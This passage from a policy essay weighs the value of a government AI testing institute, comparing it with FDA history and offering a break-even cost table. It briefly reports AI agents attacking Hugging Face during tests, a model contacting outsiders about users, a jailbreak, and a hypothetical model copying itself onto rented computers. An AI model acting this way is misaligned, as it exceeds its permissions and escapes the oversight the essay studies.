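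It is hard to say how much harm this testing prevented. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative, and hired testers might have found some of the same faults. Still, fixing a fault before release helps users immediately, whereas readiness helps only if a crisis occurs, officials consult the institute, and its advice improves their response.

Routine work also builds much of an agency's readiness for a crisis. The FDA could send its inspectors after the elixir in 1937 because it already employed them for everyday work such as checking fruit. The Hygienic Laboratory's skill with antitoxin came partly from supplying federal hospitals. An AI institute that waited for a crisis would have no recent practice, few contacts at the companies and trouble keeping good staff. Most of an institute's budget pays for present work and readiness together, because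 the same testers provide both. The choice between them matters for the extra money that proponents want for emergency staff, secure computers and contingency plans.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The histories of 1938 and 1962 make readiness look very valuable, because the FDA's expertise helped keep thalidomide off the American market. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discuss the comparison with AI in their paper *An FDA for AI?* The events of 2026 suggest that AI's case differs in several ways.

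A drug does no harm until someone takes it, so a reviewer who blocks its sale and controls its trials can prevent most of the danger. But an AI model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during the company's own tests. A drug's composition also stays the same after approval, while developers keep changing a model's safeguards and tools, and users keep finding new ways around them. UK AISI helped test Fable before launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a jailbreak within days.

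Delay also helped Frances Kelsey in a way that it might not help an AI tester. While she waited for better data on thalidomide, injuries abroad revealed the drug's danger. A country that refused to approve an AI model could still be harmed by it, because a criminal could use a copy on sale abroad to attack one of the country's hospitals.

Safety is also harder to define for AI models than for drugs. The FDA can weigh a sedative's risks against the relief it gives, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. These differences weaken the case for copying drug approval more than the case for having expert staff, who would have to investigate incidents and keep revising tests after release.

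People who disagree about drug-style approval still favour policies that would need a competent testing body. Winter and Bullock reject a licensing system for now. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval before release for the most advanced models, but also sets out preparatory measures that governments should pursue first.

### Objections and replies

#### Officials may ignore testers who have no authority

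CAISI's marginal role in the events of 2026 makes this objection hard to dismiss. Wilkinson and colleagues would respond by giving the institutes formal roles in a crisis, and FAS would give the director direct access to the president. Both concede that expertise is not enough, and both describe an institute with more standing than CAISI has had. The existing centre would therefore not deliver the value they promise.

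The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel of officials and company experts, shows what a voluntary body can achieve and where its powers fall short. After Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts through Microsoft's systems in 2023, the board published a report that called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had at first given the wrong cause for the breach. But the board completed only three major investigations. When it examined intrusions into telephone networks, companies grew reluctant to share information, and it could not compel them to do so. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with full-time members and the power to demand records.

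#### Testing skills date quickly

AI changes much faster than drugs or coal mines. Egan and colleagues note that in the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI action plan and its delivery in July 2025, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. An evaluator who left the field for two years would have a lot to relearn.

The obvious remedy is constant testing, so readiness again depends on routine work. Some parts of readiness last longer, such as security clearances, working relationships and experience of running an investigation. Written plans can become outdated without anyone noticing. The government first published its national plan for cyber incidents in 2016 and did not substantially revise it for eight years.

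#### Access depends on the companies being tested

A developer can stop cooperating just when an institute most needs its records. Even without a crisis, disclosing a model's problems can harm its developer. Anthropic was criticised in 2025 after reporting that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to contact outsiders about users' misconduct, although other companies' models were found to behave similarly. Egan and colleagues cite a report that lawyers advised one developer not to work with the government on tests for weapons-related dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

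Congress could protect companies from some liability when they share information, or require them to share it. The president has also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to demand information from industry, as the Biden administration did in 2023 for reports on advanced AI models. Critics said this stretched a wartime power too far. The Act's main authorities lapsed in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them when Egan and colleagues finished their report. A crisis might make companies more willing to cooperate or their lawyers more cautious, and an institute without legal powers cannot know in advance which will happen.

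#### An institute may reassure the public and weaken demand for a law

In the 1940s Congress could point to the Bureau of Mines' inspectors while leaving mine owners free to ignore them. Britain has the better-funded AI institute but still no law requiring AI models to pass its tests. Wilkinson and colleagues say the government pledged to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment. The institute plays no part in that explanation, though ministers may find it easier to wait if they can say experts are already testing the models.

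Winter and Bullock reply to people who want stricter rules that sweeping measures, such as a treaty banning the most advanced AI, have no realistic chance in the near future, so building capacity gives up little. This argument is convincing for a treaty but less so for a moderate testing law, which several members of Congress were proposing by the end of 2026. An institute could reduce the risk by publishing what it cannot test and which companies refused access. CAISI could hardly do this after it stopped publishing its assessments.

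#### Private evaluators could do the job

METR and Redwood Research supplied most of the independent analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Private groups can also often pay more than the government. In one budget request, the highest salary under the heading that covered CAISI's predecessor was $164,000 a year, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. Some scholars want the government to license private regulators that would compete for developers' business. Bullock (2026) considers such schemes compatible with building public capacity.

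Governments would probably still need a public testing body even if they used private evaluators. Evaluators who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient, and someone in government would have to recognize lenient work. Testing whether a model could help someone build nuclear or biological weapons can also depend on classified information that few private groups are allowed to see. Private evaluators could do much of the routine testing, while a smaller public staff checked their work and handled the most sensitive tests.

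#### A government could misuse the capacity

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports building regulatory capacity but warns that a government able to monitor and control AI use in detail could violate people's rights. Bullock admits he cannot rule out abuse. He expects companies to benefit anyway, because public demand for regulation may surge and they would rather face a competent regulator. The order against Anthropic partly supports him, because the government already had the power to shut off a model, and weak testing capacity did not stop officials from using that power bluntly.

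### An illustrative break-even sum

A simple calculation shows how much readiness would have to be worth to justify an institute's cost. Suppose the institute costs $20 million a year, the amount in the House committee's bill. Suppose also that a regulatory window has a 10 per cent chance of opening each year, and that routine testing is worth nothing. The second and third assumptions are only illustrative, and the third clearly undervalues routine testing.

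value needed per window = yearly cost ÷ (yearly chance of a window × chance that officials consult the institute)

On average, the government would pay for ten years of readiness for each window. To justify that spending, the institute's help would have to be worth $200 million per window if officials always consulted it, or $800 million per consultation if they consulted it in only one window in four. Under the same assumptions, the thresholds for the larger proposals are much higher.

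| Yearly budget | Value needed if always consulted | Value needed if consulted one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million (House committee's bill) | $200 million | $800 million |
| $59.2 million (Egan and colleagues) | $592 million | About $2.4 billion |
| $155 million (upper estimate by FAS, without set-up costs) | $1.55 billion | $6.2 billion |

These thresholds are high but not absurd. Cutting the damage from an attack as costly as WannaCry by a tenth would save $800 million, though much of the saving would go to other countries. A better-drafted law can also save money gradually. Peltzman put the net cost of the 1962 drug amendments at $330 million to $400 million a year. If that disputed estimate were right, a version of the law with a net cost one-tenth lower would have saved $200 million in five or six years and $800 million in 20 to 24 years, in the dollars of the time.

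Doubling the chance that officials consult the institute would lower the threshold as much as halving its budget. For a $20 million institute, raising that chance from one in four to one in two would lower the threshold from $800 million to $400 million. Doubling the yearly chance of a window would have the same effect, and the assumed 10 per cent may be too low after the events of 2026. At 50 per cent, the institute would need to be worth only $40 million per window if officials always consulted it.

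The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Routine testing has some value. If it justified half of the $20 million, both thresholds for readiness would fall by half.
- Only the improvement over the next-best source of help counts. If the National Security Agency or METR could have given nearly the same advice, the institute deserves credit only for the difference.
- An institute could do harm by delaying a good law or supplying a bad test, and that cost would have to come off its value.
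- Smaller budgets may buy less than proportionate readiness. A $20 million centre might be too small to help in a large emergency, however cheap it looks in the table.
- A very rare catastrophe could outweigh every ordinary incident, so an average value per window may mean little.

Winter and Bullock rely on the last of these points. They argue that even if the money had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, the remaining chance of helping with such an important technology would justify the cost a thousand times over. If they are right about the stakes, $20 million a year is trivial. But the same reasoning would justify almost any spending with a small chance of helping, so a government cannot use it to choose between options. To decide whether to give the next $20 million to CAISI, to the National Security Agency or to hospitals' computer security, it would need to estimate how much each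 would add.

### What readiness requires

Access agreements would have to cover emergencies as well as tests before release. FAS wants CAISI to develop procedures for emergency access to models, but after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, investigators would also need the agents' messages and written reasoning. An agreement could name these records, require the company to preserve them and set a deadline for handing them over. It should also let the institute choose which dates and systems to examine, a choice that METR and Redwood did not have.

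An institute would need staff with security clearances before the crisis, because background checks take time. FAS proposes 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing centre that could hold a company's model without exposing it to foreign spies. It cites an estimate that this work would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than developers use to train a large model. Preparing the building would take longer than preparing the chips, so FAS wants planning to begin immediately and would borrow space at Energy Department laboratories in the meantime.

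Incident procedures should settle who acts first. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal power could stop it. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance the conditions that trigger emergency powers, and to open those powers to scrutiny by courts and the public. Officials would also have to practise the procedures. In 2024 the cybersecurity agency CISA ran two exercises on AI incidents with companies and other agencies, and used what it learned to write a guide to sharing information.

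Stored test results can save days of argument. After the Fable jailbreak, earlier results listing the exact versions and safeguards tested would have let officials compare Fable with other models without relying on Anthropic. Testers could then have rerun the most relevant tests on current models. The institute should also record failed tests and known blind spots, so that nobody treats a missing result as proof of safety.

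Draft rules would shape a law more than any other part of readiness. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to reduce the use of certain greenhouse gases. American officials led the drafting of a text years before other governments were ready to accept it. A draft AI law could specify which models it covers, what records developers must provide, who does the testing and what happens if a developer refuses. It should also let officials replace an outdated test without going back to Congress, which the clothing law of 1953 did not allow.
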